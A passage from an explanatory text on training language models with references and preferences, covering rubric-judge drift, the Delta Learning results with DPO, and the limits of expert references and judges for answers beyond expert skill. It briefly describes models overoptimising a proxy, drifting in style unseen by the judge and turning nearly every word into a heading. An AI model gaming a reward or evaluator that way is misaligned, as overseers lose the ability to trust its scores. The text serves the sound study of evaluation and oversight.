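Training on the rubrics alone doubled the average sentence length. The rubric judge gave both trained versions the same score, so the scores didn't show that one had drifted so far from human style. A short program that counts words can easily detect this drift if it has human stories for comparison.

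Human averages for features such as sentence length work better as a warning than as a target, because matching them doesn't make a story good and many fine authors are far from average. When a model's sentences become much longer than those of any group of human writers, a developer should find out why, even if the win rate is still rising.

### Learning from answers that are worse than the model's

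Imitating weak references makes a strong model worse, but comparing two weak answers can make it better. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, illustrated this with a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold headings in an answer. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B in different ways, using DPO for the preferences:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
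|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two headings to three | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with three headings to another with three | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings pulled its heading count down towards three. Training it to prefer three headings to two pushed the count far above both examples and above its own starting point. This happens because the DPO formula depends only on the difference between the two answers. Whatever they have in common cancels out, including their shared weaknesses, and the model learns to move in the direction of the difference.

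The same thing happened with general quality, though the effect was much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of answers from weaker models. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 63.9 before training. Training it to imitate the better answer in each pair lowered the score to 56.1, while training it to prefer the better answer to the worse one raised the score to 64.5.

Geng and colleagues then repeated the preference training of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Tülu 3's developers had used answers from models with as many as 72 billion parameters and had asked GPT-4o to choose the best. Geng and colleagues instead treated answers from a model with 3 billion parameters as better than those from one with 1.5 billion. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's performance on 11 benchmarks.

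This method worked when the preferred answers were a little worse than the model's own, but not when they were a lot worse. The contrast also doesn't set a limit on how far the model should go. The model that averaged 81 headings was a clear case of overoptimisation, as it had turned nearly every word into a heading.

All the answers in these experiments came from models, but the method could give old human references a new use. One possible source is the summaries that labelers edited in the 2020 Reddit study, since other labelers usually preferred the edited versions. A current model may write better summaries than either version, but the edits still show what people consider an improvement. Geng and colleagues suggest collecting light human edits of weak model answers for this purpose, but they haven't tested the idea.

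Such pairs can help train a model, but they can't show whether the training worked. Geng and colleagues measured their models' improvement on benchmarks, most of which have known answers.

### Answers that nobody can write or check

A reference can't measure accuracy beyond its own. Suppose experts answer 100 questions and get 90 right, and a judge marks a model's answer as correct if it agrees with the experts'. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90, while a model that makes the same ten mistakes as the experts scores 100. The reference is good enough to distinguish a model that is right half the time from one that is right 80% of the time, but near the experts' level the ranking can be backwards.

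A judge that knows more than the experts could in principle ignore their mistakes. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. When the reference contradicted what the judge model had learned in training, its scores became unreliable. The researchers could tell because they had introduced the errors themselves. On a question that no available expert can answer, an outsider can't tell whether a judge that overrules the reference is correcting a mistake or making one.

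Some difficult work can still be checked. A program can run code or check a formal proof that no one could have written, and people can often verify a solution they couldn't have found. The hard cases are answers that can't be checked in either way, such as a ten-year research plan or advice on an unprecedented policy. People may still be able to check parts of such an answer, including its sources and calculations, but that doesn't establish whether the plan or advice is good.

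Li and colleagues argue that preferences from people without expertise can't certify expert writing, let alone anything better. Expert references will have the same limit once models write better than the experts. If two models produce better plans than any available expert, each will beat the expert's plan nearly every time, so the comparison won't show which model is better. To find out, people would have to follow one of the plans and wait for the results, and even then they wouldn't know how the other would have turned out.
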